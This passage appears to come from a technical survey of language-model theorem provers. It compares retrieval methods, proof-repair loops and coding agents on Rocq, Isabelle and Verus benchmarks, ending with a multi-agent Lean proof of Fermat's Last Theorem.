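Rango includes as many whole proofs as fit, usually a few short ones. If the proof so far or the proof state is too long, Rango cuts off the beginning. Thompson and colleagues built the model's training inputs the same way, so it was trained extensively to work from examples.

Rango uses the model's suggestions in a simple procedure called rollout search. It samples a tactic, adds it to the proof and runs Rocq. If the proof is complete, the search ends. If Rocq reports an error, Rango discards the whole attempt and starts again from the theorem. Otherwise, it samples the next tactic. The search runs for up to ten minutes.

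Rollout search doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones, and its chance of success falls quickly as proofs get longer. If each sampled tactic had an even chance of being right, one attempt in 16 would complete a four-step proof, but only one in 1,024 would complete a ten-step proof. The usual method, best-first search, keeps many partial proofs and extends the most promising. Rollout search still did slightly better on 500 theorems, proving 30.0% compared with 28.4% for the better of two best-first versions.

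### An example from CompCert

In CompCert, `memval_inject f v1 v2` means that the mapping `f` relates the memory value `v1` to `v2`. By the theorem `memval_inject_compose`, if `f` relates `v1` to `v2` and `g` relates `v2` to `v3`, then the composition of `f` and `g` relates `v1` to `v3`. Rango proved this theorem with the help of two earlier proofs.

| Point in the proof | Retrieved proof | What Rango wrote |
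|---|---|---|
| Start | `val_inject_compose`, the same claim for ordinary values, from another file | `intros. inv H; inv H0; econstructor.` |
| Later | `memval_inject_incr`, a different claim about memory values, from the same file | `auto. eapply val_inject_compose; eauto.` |

The tactic `inv` splits an assumption into cases, one for each way it could have been derived, and `econstructor` applies a matching rule from the definition of the relation in the goal. The proof of `val_inject_compose` opens with these steps, and Rango reused them with small changes. Rango could not copy the rest, which is mostly arithmetic on pointer offsets.

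The second retrieved proof ends by applying `val_inject_incr`, the corresponding lemma about ordinary values. Rango followed this pattern but replaced `val_inject_incr` with `val_inject_compose`, whose statement the lemma retriever had already found. Two earlier Rocq provers, Tactician and Proverbot9001, failed to prove this theorem.

### CoqStoq and the ablations

To train and test Rango, Thompson and colleagues collected CoqStoq, a set of 196,929 theorems with proofs from 2,226 projects on GitHub. They set aside 12 projects for the benchmark and removed any training file with a theorem statement identical to one in the test projects. CompCert accounts for 6,091 of the benchmark's 10,396 theorems, so the overall score mostly reflects performance on one compiler's proofs.

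Rango's 32.0% was a good result at the time, compared with 24.8% for Tactician and 19.3% for Proverbot9001. Tactician also reuses earlier proofs, but without a language model. It looks for earlier proof states that resemble the current one and tries the tactics that people used there. On two newer projects, which Rango's language model can't have seen in training, the difference was smaller, with 30.1% for Rango and 28.3% for Tactician. All the tools did much worse on theorems whose human proofs were long.

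The more lasting result comes from a random sample of 500 theorems, on which Thompson and colleagues tested Rango without some of its parts:

| Version | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Full Rango | 150 (30.0%) |
| No lemmas | 145 (29.0%) |
| Proofs retrieved only at the start | 111 (22.2%) |
| No proofs | 102 (20.4%) |
| No retrieval | 93 (18.6%) |

Removing the retrieved proofs reduced the number of theorems proved by 48, while removing the lemmas reduced it by 5. Lemmas may matter more than this difference suggests, because a finished proof names the lemmas it uses, so the proof retriever brings in some of them anyway. The retrieved proofs could also fill twice as many tokens as the lemmas.

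Rango lost most of the benefit when it chose its examples based on the theorem statement and kept the same ones throughout the proof. In the CompCert example, a theorem about the same relation became useful only after the first few steps had changed the goal. The best match for a theorem statement may be little help with the goals that come up halfway through.

Retrieval also partly made up for not training on the project. Thompson and colleagues trained new versions on a random selection of files from all the projects, so that the model had seen other files from the project it was tested on. On a different sample of 500 theorems, this raised the success rate without retrieval from 17.8% to 25.4%. With retrieval, the gain was smaller, from 32.0% to 36.8%. The model that used retrieval without having trained on the project still had a higher success rate than the one that had trained on it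 but didn't use retrieval.

### Crude retrieval and nearby lines

A simple retriever was enough. On the whole benchmark, Rango proved 32.0% of theorems with BM25 and 31.7% with TF-IDF. It proved only 22.0% when it compared proof states using embeddings from CodeBERT, a small neural network trained on code and English. That is not much better than its result without retrieved proofs, though that result comes from the smaller sample.

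Nobody had trained CodeBERT to compare proof states, so this isn't a fair test of embeddings in general. Training a model to compare them is harder than training a lemma retriever. A human proof includes the lemmas it uses, which gives the retriever a training target, but it doesn't record which earlier proofs would have helped to write it. Word counts probably do well here because related proof states in one project share rare identifiers, such as `memval_inject`.

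An even simpler method nearly matched BM25. Thompson and colleagues replaced both retrievers with the lines just before the theorem in its file, and this version proved 31.3% of the 10,396 theorems, only 66 fewer. Related theorems are usually close together in a file, so those lines contain both useful lemmas and proofs to imitate. The result supports the idea that models benefit from seeing finished proofs, but it weakens the case for using a retriever to find them.

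Searching helps when the relevant material is in another file. For example, `swap_cmpu_bool` is a CompCert theorem that reversing a comparison and swapping its two arguments gives the same answer. Rango's proof uses the lemma `Int.swap_cmpu`, which is from a different file and does not appear earlier in the current one. A version of Rango that alternated between retrieval and preceding lines proved 33.5% of the benchmark theorems, more than either method alone.

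### Retrieving by the shape of the proof

Rango's retriever looks for similar goals on the assumption that they have similar proofs. *RocqStar* (Kozyrev, Khramov and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this assumption on 1,927 theorems from IMM, a Rocq project about how processors order memory operations. It compared the similarity of the two statements with the distance between the two proofs for each of the 1.86 million pairs of theorems. The correlation was −0.154, so more similar statements do tend to have closer proofs, but the relationship is very weak.

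This finding is less damaging to Rango than it sounds, because a retriever needs only the few best matches to be useful, and a correlation over all pairs mostly reflects pairs that no retriever would return. Rango also compares states throughout the proof, not just theorem statements. But the finding suggests that searching for similar proofs directly could help.

Kozyrev and colleagues trained a retriever to do this. It sees only statements, but it learns to place two statements close together if their proofs are alike. They define the distance between proofs *p* and *q* as

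```
distance(p, q) = 0.7 · Lev(p, q) / max(|p|, |q|)  +  0.3 · (1 − |p ∩ q| / |p ∪ q|)
```

plus a tiny amount of random noise. `Lev` counts the tactics one has to insert, delete or change to turn one proof into the other, with a partial charge for changing a tactic into a similar one. The second term compares the sets of tactics and ignores their order. If one proof is `intros`, `destruct`, `simpl`, `auto` and the other has an extra `rewrite` before `auto`, the first fraction is 1/5 and the second is 4/5, so the distance is 0.7 · 0.2 + 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.2. In a longer version of the paper, *RocqStar* (2025), pairs below 0.3 count as similar in training and pairs above 0.65 as dissimilar.

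For more training data, they turned every intermediate proof state into a small theorem, with the remaining steps as its proof. This gave 76,524 examples from four projects. For each of 300 IMM theorems, they then showed language models seven theorems from the same file, with proofs, and allowed 12 attempts. The table compares their retriever with one that counts shared words.

| Length of human proof | GPT-4o, shared words | GPT-4o, trained retriever | Claude 3.5, shared words | Claude 3.5, trained retriever |
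|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 tactics | 48% | 51% | 58% | 61% |
| 5 to 8 | 18% | 25% | 28% | 36% |
| 9 to 20 | 11% | 14% | 16% | 21% |

The gains are consistent, but the results varied by 3 to 5 points between runs, so only the middle row is reasonably convincing. Kozyrev and colleagues suggest that short theorems with similar statements often have similar proofs, so counting shared words is good enough for them, while a long proof rarely has a close match. They kept the test theorems out of the training data, but IMM was also one of the four training projects, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the retriever would work on an unfamiliar project. Inside an agent that could plan, search and check its own proofs, using the trained retriever instead of counting shared words raised the score from 62% to 66% of 50 theorems, a difference of two theorems.

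ReCent-Prover, built by Sun and colleagues, instead searches for proofs by comparing plans. A language model writes a short English plan for every proof in the library. For a new goal, the model drafts a plan, and the retriever returns the eight finished proofs with the closest plans. It also finds lemmas by comparing each step of the new plan with an English description of each lemma.

ReCent-Prover proved 138 of 200 theorems (69%) from CoqStoq. The retrieval method accounts for little of the improvement over Rango. ReCent-Prover uses OpenAI's o4-mini, a far stronger model than Rango's, and first tries CoqHammer on every goal. CoqHammer alone proved 55 of the 200 theorems. The next table compares plans to BM25, with and without a step in which the model reviews its riskier tactics. That review caught the bad induction in `dl_align_app`.

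| Retrieval | Without review | With review | Tokens per theorem (without / with) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 118 | 130 | 30,000 / 45,500 |
| Plans | 128 | 138 | 58,500 / 66,700 |

Searching by plan added 8 to 10 theorems and increased the cost considerably. The difference between 138 and 130 is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). Because the plans changed the choice of both lemmas and proofs, we can't tell which mattered more. Sun and colleagues also did not test the language model without retrieval, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a model like o4-mini gains from seeing old proofs.

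### PROMISE and the proofs of seL4

Ahn, Yeo and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to seL4 in *PROMISE*. They replayed existing Isabelle proofs and stored 72,749 intermediate goals, each with its remaining proof steps. PROMISE searches for stored goals with a similar logical structure and gives the model the steps that followed them. It replaces the lemma names in these examples with gaps, leaving a pattern such as "simplify, then apply a rule of this kind". A second search finds the names of available lemmas to fill the gaps.

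Structure alone can return proofs about unrelated matters, so PROMISE takes the 30 best matches and ranks them again:

```
score = 0.55 · structure + 0.35 · goal + 0.10 · constants
```

Here `goal` measures how close the current goal is to the retrieved lemma's initial goal, and `constants` measures how many symbols they share. In one search, the lemma `not_empty_lc` ranked third on structure with a score of 0.43. Its goal score was 0.15 and its constants score was 0.18, so its new score was 0.31 and it fell to fourteenth. `get_ipc_buffer_words` scored only 0.34 on structure but 0.82 on goal, and rose from eighth to third.

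Ahn and colleagues compared PROMISE with their own Isabelle version of Rango on 100 easier theorems and 100 harder ones.

| Model | Easier: Rango | Easier: PROMISE | Harder: Rango | Harder: PROMISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 57 | 77 | 21 | 36 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 85 | 14 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47 | 69 | 35 | 33 |

PROMISE won five of the six comparisons, some by a wide margin. But it also differs from Rango in how it searches, filters out bad tactics and checks lemma names, so the gains can't all be attributed to retrieval. The Rango copy was also at a disadvantage because its models weren't specially trained to use retrieved proofs. GPT-4.1, the strongest of the three models, gained nothing from PROMISE on the harder theorems, and with PROMISE it did worse than GPT-3.5 on both sets. Ahn and colleagues suspect that the detailed prompt and its examples held GPT-4.1 to a less efficient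 approach than it would have used without them. If so, examples may become less valuable, or even a hindrance, as models improve, though one model's results on one benchmark are weak evidence for this.

### Verus, English and TLA+

Most of this evidence comes from Rocq and Isabelle, where a proof is a sequence of tactics. In Verus, a proof consists of loop invariants, assertions and lemma calls inside the program. *Towards Repository-Level Program Verification with Large Language Models* (Zhong and Si, 2025) tests whether retrieval also works there. Its system, RagVerus, shows the model up to three functions that resemble the current one, first without their proof annotations and then with them.

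With five attempts at each of 139 small, self-contained tasks, GPT-4o succeeded on 18.0% when given fixed examples and 60.4% when given retrieved ones. The prompts were equally long, so the choice of examples must have caused the difference. But the pool of examples included the other tasks in the benchmark, which may be more alike than functions in a real project.

For a harder test, Zhong and Si collected 755 proof tasks from four open-source Verus projects. On these tasks, RagVerus also retrieved the signatures of functions and lemmas that the proof might need. The baseline could repair its proofs after errors but could not retrieve anything. In the table, "simple" tasks need no lemmas from elsewhere in the project, while "complex" tasks do.

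| Tasks | Proved without retrieval | Proved with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| VeriSMo, simple (52) | 7 | 23 |
| VeriSMo, complex (331) | 52 | 52 |
| Other three projects, simple (30) | 10 | 11 |
| Other three projects, complex (342) | 42 | 67 |

VeriSMo, the largest of the four projects, is a security module for virtual machines. Zhong and Si note that retrieval did not change how many of its complex tasks were proved. They found that similar-looking tasks there often needed different lemmas, and that some needed more lemmas than RagVerus could return. Retrieval did help with complex tasks in the other projects, so its benefits are not limited to easy proofs. Even with retrieval, about four in five of the 755 tasks remained unproved.

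Proofs in ordinary mathematical English also seem to be useful examples. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Language Models are Mimetic Theorem Provers*, found that models wrote better proofs when they were given retrieved proofs and not just the theorems. They call the models "mimetic" because the models apply techniques from the retrieved text to new theorems. Human experts judged these proofs, so the result is less certain than one from a proof checker, but it suggests that the benefit isn't limited to copying the syntax of a formal language.

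TLA+, a language for describing distributed systems, is an exception. Its proofs break a claim into smaller claims until automatic provers can handle each one. Zhou and Tripakis (2025), in *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation*, tried retrieval for these smallest claims. They built a database from a public collection of TLA+ examples, retrieved the claims most similar to the new one along with their proofs, and asked a model to prove the new claim. This worked no better than a simple rule that gives the provers every available definition and assumption. The experiment was preliminary, and the paper reports no figures for it.

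The failure is not very surprising, because a TLA+ proof at that level is usually one line listing the facts to use, so an example contains no induction or sequence of steps to copy. The database also came from other projects, so it could not show the model the conventions of the project it was working on. Zhou and Tripakis did not test retrieval on the harder problem of deciding how to split a large claim, where an old proof might help more.

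### When a retrieved proof misleads

In the TLA+ experiment, irrelevant parts of the retrieved proofs sometimes made the model's own proofs worse. Zhong and Si saw a similar effect when they gave their model random examples and dependencies. It succeeded on 18 of the 129 tasks from IronKV, a distributed database, compared with 21 without retrieval and 27 with properly chosen material. The differences are small, but they suggest that retrieving bad examples may give worse results than retrieving nothing.

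Examples that look right but need a different argument are harder to avoid than random ones. Two of the small Verus tasks have the same arrangement of loops but need different invariants, because one is about selecting elements and the other is about a sum. A retriever that compares code will return one as a model for the other. Both tasks belong to a group of 38 array tasks, on which retrieval by English summaries led to 23 successes and retrieval by code led to 19. Retrieval by code worked better on the other two groups.

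In one example from interactive proof, the Isabelle version of Rango tried to prove the seL4 lemma `akernel_invs`, that a call to the kernel preserves certain properties of the system. The lemma's existing proof unfolds one definition and then runs one automatic tactic with two lemmas. Rango retrieved a lemma with many of the same words but a much more complicated proof, which began by considering different kinds of event separately. The model kept producing faulty variants of that proof until it ran out of attempts.

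PROMISE succeeded on this lemma because it found `akernel_invs_det_ext`, which has the same proof and differs in its statement by only one type. Reusing such a proof is a fair use of a library, and large projects have many near-copies like this. But Ahn and colleagues excluded only the target theorem from retrieval, so their scores include cases where the model needed to do little more than copy a proof. The example is better evidence that the wrong proof can do harm than that PROMISE can recognise a subtle resemblance.

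### Agents that read the project themselves

Rango's retriever has to choose examples before the model has tried anything, while a coding agent can retrieve them after a failed attempt has shown what is wrong. The agent that Kozyrev and colleagues built can look up the proof of any theorem in the project by name. After five failed proof checks in a row, it also receives proofs of theorems similar to the goal it is stuck on, and a language model explains which of their steps might help. Removing this whole recovery step, which also includes criticism and a new plan, reduced the share of the 50 theorems proved from 66% to 48%, a much larger effect than changing the retriever.

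Another Rocq agent, AutoRocq, usually looks for lemmas or earlier proofs when it reaches a new proof state or after several tactics have failed. According to *ProofCoder* (2026), AutoRocq outperformed Rango in its original evaluation.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the separate retriever in *RAIN*. Their agent searches the project's files, chooses which statements and proofs to read, and searches again when an error shows that something is missing. They argue that a fixed retriever is brittle because the model is unlikely to ever see the decisive lemma if the retriever leaves it out. RAIN proved 90.3% of a sample from CoqStoq, but it used a much stronger model than Rango's and received detailed feedback from Rocq after each failure, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from reading old proofs.

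## The loop between proof writer and checker

RAIN, the agent that looks through a project's files for itself, runs the same basic loop as the provers that came before it. In outline, the proof loop is:

```
prove(theorem, budget):
    context = theorem + retrieved lemmas and proofs
    attempt = model(context)
    while budget remains:
        result = check(attempt)
        if result is "accepted": return attempt
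        context = context + result + anything newly retrieved
        attempt = model(context)
    return "no proof found"
```

Only `check` has to be reliable. The rest determines how often the loop succeeds and what it costs.

Provers differ mostly in how much the model writes before each check. If it writes one tactic at a time, it always has the current goal to work from but no overall plan. Writing the complete proof lets it plan, but it then has to guess the later goals. For the list theorem, it would have to predict that `simpl` leaves `length (rev l' ++ [n])` on the left-hand side before Rocq displays that goal.

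### Searching one tactic at a time

Rango writes one tactic at a time and starts again from the theorem after any error. The seL4 prover that He and colleagues published in July 2026 keeps its partial proofs in a tree, so it can go back to an earlier state and try something else. Each round goes as follows:

1. The program picks up to five promising proof states from the tree.
2. For each of them, a small language model proposes 128 possible next steps.
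3. Isabelle runs the steps, and the program tries to repair those that Isabelle rejects.
4. The program drops any new state that duplicates an existing one or has a counterexample.
5. It scores the remaining states and adds them to the tree.

If the search runs out of budget, Sledgehammer tries to finish the proof from the 16 best states.

The score of a state is the average log-probability that the model gave to the steps leading to it:

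```
score = (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + ... + ln p_L) / L
```

Dividing the sum of the log probabilities by the number of steps, L, stops the search from always preferring short proofs. Suppose the program reaches one state from the theorem in two steps, each with probability 0.5, and another in six steps, each with probability 0.6. The sums are −1.39 and −3.06, so without the division the program would explore the first state. The averages are −0.69 and −0.51, so it explores the second.

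The filter in step 4 prevents a lot of useless work. For a theorem about overflow in signed addition, the model proposed 8,445 steps. Of these, 44.2% led to duplicate states, and 52.3% of the remaining states had counterexamples, leaving about 27% worth exploring. He and colleagues found that looking for counterexamples saves effort but does not directly raise the success rate.

The repairs in step 3 deal with two common mistakes. If a tactic fails, the program tries the lemmas named in it with the 12 most common tactics. If a lemma doesn't exist, the program tries the three most similarly spelled names among 128 facts that MePo, the old Isabelle filter, selects as relevant. The system therefore uses retrieval only to correct names that the model has already written.

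### Training instead of retrieval

He and colleagues decided against relying on retrieved proofs as examples for the model. A new module of seL4 often has no comparable proofs in the library. They argue that even when a similar proof exists, current retrievers do not reliably find it in a large project, and that bad examples can make the model's proofs worse.

They trained the model on seL4's own proofs instead, using 181,887 pairs of a proof state and the step a person took from it. Using tree search without Sledgehammer, the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral proved no theorems before this training and 59.8% afterwards. The full system proved 77.6%, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. It still proved about 70% of the theorems in three parts of seL4 they had left out of the training data.

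However, their own experiment with an untrained model suggests that retrieval can help a great deal. They ran DeepSeek v3.2, a general-purpose model, on a random sample of 200 theorems:

| Version | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek alone | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek with tree search | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek with tree search and retrieval | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek with tree search, retrieval and Sledgehammer | 52.0% |
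| Full system with the trained model | 70.0% |

The retriever, modelled on Rango's, supplied lemmas and similar proof steps, and added more than 20 percentage points. The table has no row for the trained model with retrieval, so we can't tell whether retrieval would still help after training. The benefits of training and retrieval probably overlap, because a model trained on most of seL4 has already seen many of its lemma names and the tactics its authors prefer.

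Training did not teach the model to use every helpful lemma. The human proof of the seL4 lemma `hv_inv_ex`, which is about handling memory faults, is a single tactic that cites five existing lemmas. The search used none of the lemmas written for this purpose, so it built a 29-step proof from more basic facts. The kernel accepted this longer proof.

### The drop on long proofs

This system does worst on long proofs. He and colleagues report a success rate of only about 20% on the 393 theorems whose human proofs exceed 10 lines, which implies roughly 85% on theorems with shorter proofs. The theorems it proved account for just 36.2% of the lines of human proof in the test, which is probably a better guide to how much labour it could save than its overall success rate of 77.6%.

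He and colleagues also estimate that their system would save experts about 80% of the effort of writing proofs. The estimate gives a one-line proof the same weight as a fifty-line one, and almost all of the saving comes from theorems the system proves unaided. When the system received the first half of each human proof, its success rate rose only from 77.6% to 79.2%.

The failed searches rarely got stuck near the start. Of 451 failures, only 17 stalled within 10 steps, while 145 got past 60. The searches kept finding steps that Isabelle accepted but never completed the proof. An analysis of another 241 failures covered 7.77 million attempted steps. Isabelle rejected about 70% of them, and about 61% of the errors came from names that did not exist. He and colleagues conclude that the model needs better knowledge of the available lemmas and better long-range planning. Retrieval is meant to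 provide the first of these, so their analysis of failures somewhat weakens their case against it.

### Repairing a complete proof

A model that writes the whole proof at once can at least start with a plan. In *Proof Automation with Large Language Models*, Lu, Delaware and Zhang (2024) examined 520 errors in Rocq proofs written by GPT-3.5. The model often had the right overall structure but got the details wrong. Half of the errors came from applying a lemma or assumption that did not fit the goal, and another 15% came from citing something that did not exist.

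PALM has a language model write one complete proof, then uses ordinary programs to repair it. It runs the proof tactic by tactic and has a rule for each common kind of error. If a proof cites `in_remove_all`, which does not exist, PALM tries similar names until Rocq accepts one, in this case `in_remove_all_preserve`. If a lemma exists but doesn't apply as written, a CoqHammer tactic looks for another way to use it.

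When no rule works, PALM calls CoqHammer on the current goal. If CoqHammer fails, PALM undoes the last tactic and tries CoqHammer on the previous goal, and so on. If CoqHammer can't prove one case of an induction, PALM drops the whole induction.

GPT-3.5 made a good start on proving that *a* ≤ *a* · *a* for every integer *a* by splitting the proof into cases for zero, positive and negative numbers. It then tried induction for the positive case, which failed. PALM discarded the induction and gave the whole positive case to CoqHammer, which proved it without induction. CoqHammer also proved the negative case after GPT-3.5's attempt failed.

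PALM proved 40.4% of 10,842 theorems, while GPT-3.5 alone proved 3.7%. Much of this gain came from CoqHammer. Without returning to earlier goals, PALM's success rate fell to 6.5%. CoqHammer by itself proves 26.6% of theorems on a slightly larger version of the same benchmark, so the model mainly contributed by breaking theorems into pieces CoqHammer could handle.

PALM also gives the model retrieved lemmas, and removing them lowered the success rate only from 40.4% to 38.2%. Yet when Lu and colleagues examined 100 failures, they found that 58 lacked a lemma the proof needed. Removing the retriever measures only the benefit of the lemmas it found, and it had missed many important ones. CoqHammer also selects lemmas, which makes up for some of the loss.

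### Keeping the parts that work

Rocq normally stops at the first error, so a mistake in one case can hide correct proofs of later cases. *Cobblestone* (Kasibatla, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) gets around this with `admit`, a command that tells Rocq to skip a goal for now, though the final proof contains no `admit`. It samples four complete proofs from a model. When a tactic fails, *Cobblestone* replaces that tactic and the rest of its branch with `admit` and goes on to the next branch. It then keeps the branches that worked and treats each unproved goal as a new problem, trying CoqHammer before asking the model again.

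Cobblestone was tested on 100 theorems from CoqGym, an older collection of Rocq projects, and 100 from coq-wigderson, a verified graph-colouring algorithm whose first files appeared after GPT-4's training data ended. For comparison, PALM ran 15 times on each theorem so that both systems used about the same number of tokens.

| Method | CoqGym | coq-wigderson |
|---|---|---|
| CoqHammer | 30% | 27% |
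| GPT-4, 20 complete proofs | 25% | 19% |
| Cobblestone without CoqHammer | 25% | 16% |
| Cobblestone | 48% | 38% |
| PALM, 15 runs | 52% | 30% |
| Cobblestone or PALM | 61% | 42% |

Splitting up failed proofs helped because it produced smaller goals that CoqHammer could prove. Without CoqHammer, it was no better than asking GPT-4 for 20 complete proofs. An average run cost $1.25 and took about 15 minutes.

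Some of the remaining failures were due to missing information. Kasibatla and colleagues also ran versions of Cobblestone that received the structure of a proof, relevant lemmas, or both, as if from an expert. Including the theorems these versions proved raised the totals to 58% on CoqGym and 55% on coq-wigderson. Neither PALM nor the automatic version of Cobblestone lets the model search for such information after a failure.

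### How RAIN searches and checks

PALM can drop a bad induction but can't replace it with a better one, because it never prompts the model for a new plan. In RAIN, Zhou and colleagues leave all repairs to the model, which can rewrite any part of the proof after each check, from one lemma name to the whole approach.

RAIN first builds an index of the project that lists the name, statement and location of every lemma and theorem, file by file. The model can browse the statements in a file, search names and source text across the project, and open the code around a match. Only the definitions that appear in the theorem's statement are in the model's input from the start.

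Suppose the model leaves out `app_length` when proving the list theorem and writes `rewrite IH` straight after `simpl`. Rocq reports that it cannot find `length (rev l')` in the goal, but its command-line error does not show the goal. That message is not enough to determine whether the model chose the wrong assumption, used it in the wrong direction or made a mistake earlier.

Just before the failing tactic, RAIN inserts a command that prints the proof state, then runs Rocq again. The printed state shows that the goal contains `length (rev l' ++ [n])`, so the model can search the index for the fact it needs about `length` and `++`.

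RAIN also collects up to three errors in each check. To get past an error, it temporarily skips the rest of that branch with `admit`, much as Cobblestone does. If three cases of an induction fail in similar ways, the induction itself may be the problem, and the model gets this evidence after one check instead of three.

### Results on CoqStoq

With DeepSeek-v4-flash, a cheap model, RAIN proved 91 of 100 randomly chosen CoqStoq theorems in one attempt each. Rango proved 32% of the full benchmark, though with a much weaker model. PALM is a fairer comparison because Zhou and colleagues ran it with the same model as RAIN. PALM could process 93 of the 100 theorems and proved 61 of those in up to 40 attempts, while RAIN proved 84 of the 93 in one attempt. Of 71 theorems from another project, RAIN proved 68 and Cobblestone 38, even though Cobblestone had three times as long.

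However, one attempt by RAIN involves much more work than one by PALM. It can last 30 minutes and include many searches and checks. RAIN used a median of 403,000 tokens per theorem but an average of 3.05 million, because a few theorems took far more than the rest. ReCent-Prover, the system that retrieves proofs by comparing plans, proved 69% of a different CoqStoq sample with about 67,000 tokens per theorem, not counting those used to build its database. RAIN is clearly more successful, but some of its advantage comes from using more computation.

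General coding agents do almost as well. Zhou and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode ten attempts at each of the same 100 theorems. Pass@10 is the share of theorems proved at least once in those ten attempts. They ran Claude Code with other companies' models, so its results do not measure Anthropic's models.

| Model | Agent | Pass@10 | Successful attempts |
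|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | RAIN | 94% | 89.8% |
| | Claude Code | 93% | 85.7% |
| | OpenCode | 91% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | RAIN | 55% | 36.7% |
| | Claude Code | 51% | 24.2% |
| | OpenCode | 48% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | RAIN | 95% | 92.7% |
| | Codex | 96% | 94.7% |

The choice of model matters far more here than the choice of agent. RAIN's special feedback helps most with Qwen, the weakest of the three models. With GPT-5.4, it gives no advantage in success rate, perhaps because that model's first attempt is often nearly right.

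RAIN's clearer advantage is cost. On theorems that both agents could prove, an attempt using DeepSeek cost an average of 1.4 cents with RAIN and 2.8 cents with Claude Code. Using GPT-5.4, it cost 52 cents with RAIN and 62 cents with Codex, and both agents took about the same time. The choice of model will matter more to most users, because RAIN cost about 36 times as much per attempt using GPT-5.4 as it did using DeepSeek, and proved only one more theorem.

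### Removing the feedback

Zhou and colleagues then removed RAIN's two kinds of extra feedback. They again used DeepSeek and ten attempts per theorem:

| Version | Pass@10 | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full RAIN | 95% | 90.9% |
| Without the proof state | 94% | 88.0% |
| Without multiple errors | 95% | 91.4% |
| Without either | 92% | 86.8% |

Showing the model the proof state slightly raised the share of successful attempts. Collecting several errors saved money but did not raise that share. With both kinds of feedback, RAIN cost 25.6% less and took 30.9% less time than with neither. So the feedback mostly helps the model find proofs faster, and it would probably have found them anyway.

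Even the version without either kind of feedback proved 92 of the 100 theorems within ten attempts. A current model that can search a project, edit a file and run Rocq is already a strong prover for theorems of this kind.

### A newer project and longer proofs

CoqStoq's projects have been public for years, so the training data for DeepSeek's model may include some of their proofs. To reduce this risk, Zhou and colleagues tested the agents on Parcas, a Rocq project about the running time of parallel programs. Its author uploaded it on 29 May 2026, five weeks after DeepSeek released the model. RAIN and OpenCode each proved 98 of 100 theorems within ten attempts, and Claude Code proved 94. RAIN succeeded in 93.3% of its attempts, a slightly higher rate than on CoqStoq. This is good evidence that the agents can prove theorems they have not memorized, although the training data may include similar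 arguments from other projects.

The evidence on long proofs is weaker. Only 11 of the 100 CoqStoq theorems have human proofs of more than 30 steps. RAIN proved nine of them at least once, including all five with more than 50 steps. But it succeeded in only 51.8% of its attempts at these 11, compared with 95.7% for the other 89.

RAIN's drop is hard to compare with the seL4 prover's fall to about 20%, which looks steeper, because the two figures come from different projects, provers and measures of length, and RAIN had a much stronger model. Eleven theorems are too few to show whether agents have overcome the problem of long proofs, which Zhou and colleagues still regard as a distinct weakness. The five theorems that RAIN never proved all come from the formal proof of the four-colour theorem, which uses an unusually compact style of Rocq, so some failures may have more to do with unfamiliar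 notation than with length.

### What the agent's own searches add

RAIN still depends on retrieval, but its model chooses what to look for and when, and it can read a proof before deciding whether it is useful. Earlier systems retrieve by a fixed procedure. PALM picks its lemmas once, before the model writes anything. Rango picks new ones before every tactic, but always by the same formula.

The experiments do not isolate how much searching the project contributes. RAIN differs from PALM in its feedback, repairs and amount of computation as well as its searches. Comparing RAIN with Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode doesn't isolate the effect of searching either, because they can all search a project too. The experiment that removed RAIN's feedback left its searches in place. A direct test would give the same agent the same feedback and budget, once with free access to the project and once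 with a fixed list of lemmas from a good retriever.

Indirect evidence suggests that finding lemmas matters. Retrieval raised DeepSeek's score on seL4 from 12.5% to 33.0%, and a needed lemma was missing in most of the failures that Lu and colleagues examined. These results show the value of having the right lemmas, but an agent may not be the best way to find them. RAIN's search matches names and source text, so the model often has to guess part of a lemma's name. In a project with unusual names, it could easily miss a lemma that a search by meaning would find. Zhou and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of search, with the agent still choosing the searches.

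### Many agents working on one proof

When many agents work on the same proof, the library changes while they search it. In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in Lean in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. It has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The proof is mathematics rather than software verification, but it uses about as many theorems as there are in the seL4 collection that He and colleagues used, which has 29,125.

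The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated each other's work, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab involved in the software that solved the problem.

That software, Prove2Me, keeps a shared graph of theorem statements. An agent can prove a large theorem by relying on other statements in the graph, including unproved ones, which become tasks for other agents. In the list example, one agent could state `app_length` and use it to finish the main theorem while another agent proved `app_length`. Nobody can edit a statement after submitting it (Chen, Lu and colleagues, *Prove2Me*, 2026), so nobody can break a proof that relies on `app_length` by changing what `app_length` says.

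Every statement also has a plain-English description that agents can search. They are instructed to look for an existing theorem before adding a new one. Otherwise, two agents may state the same lemma in incompatible ways, so that neither can use the other's proof. The project lead can also set out the main lemmas in advance, so that the agents work from a common version.

Agents can also submit a proof that a statement is false. In a smaller project, one agent built a proof on a lemma that a second agent then disproved. The first agent added a missing condition, and the corrected lemma completed that part of the proof.

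The Fermat project is good evidence that agents need shared records at this scale, but it was not a controlled experiment. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who started it, also leads the Columbia group that developed Prove2Me. In their report on smaller projects, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the platform's effect from that of stronger models. Still, about 7% of the final Fermat proof, excluding boilerplate, came from the failed attempts, so the agents in those attempts could clearly write valid proofs. Their main problem seems to have been keeping track of what they had already proved.

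## Writing code, specification and proof together

In nearly every experiment so far, someone gave the prover a theorem, usually one that people had already proved about human-written code. If a model writes the software too, a person can write the theorem before the model starts, or the model can derive it from a request in ordinary language or from existing code. The proof loop runs the same way in each case, but the mistakes it catches depend on where the theorem came from.

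### One bug and three specifications

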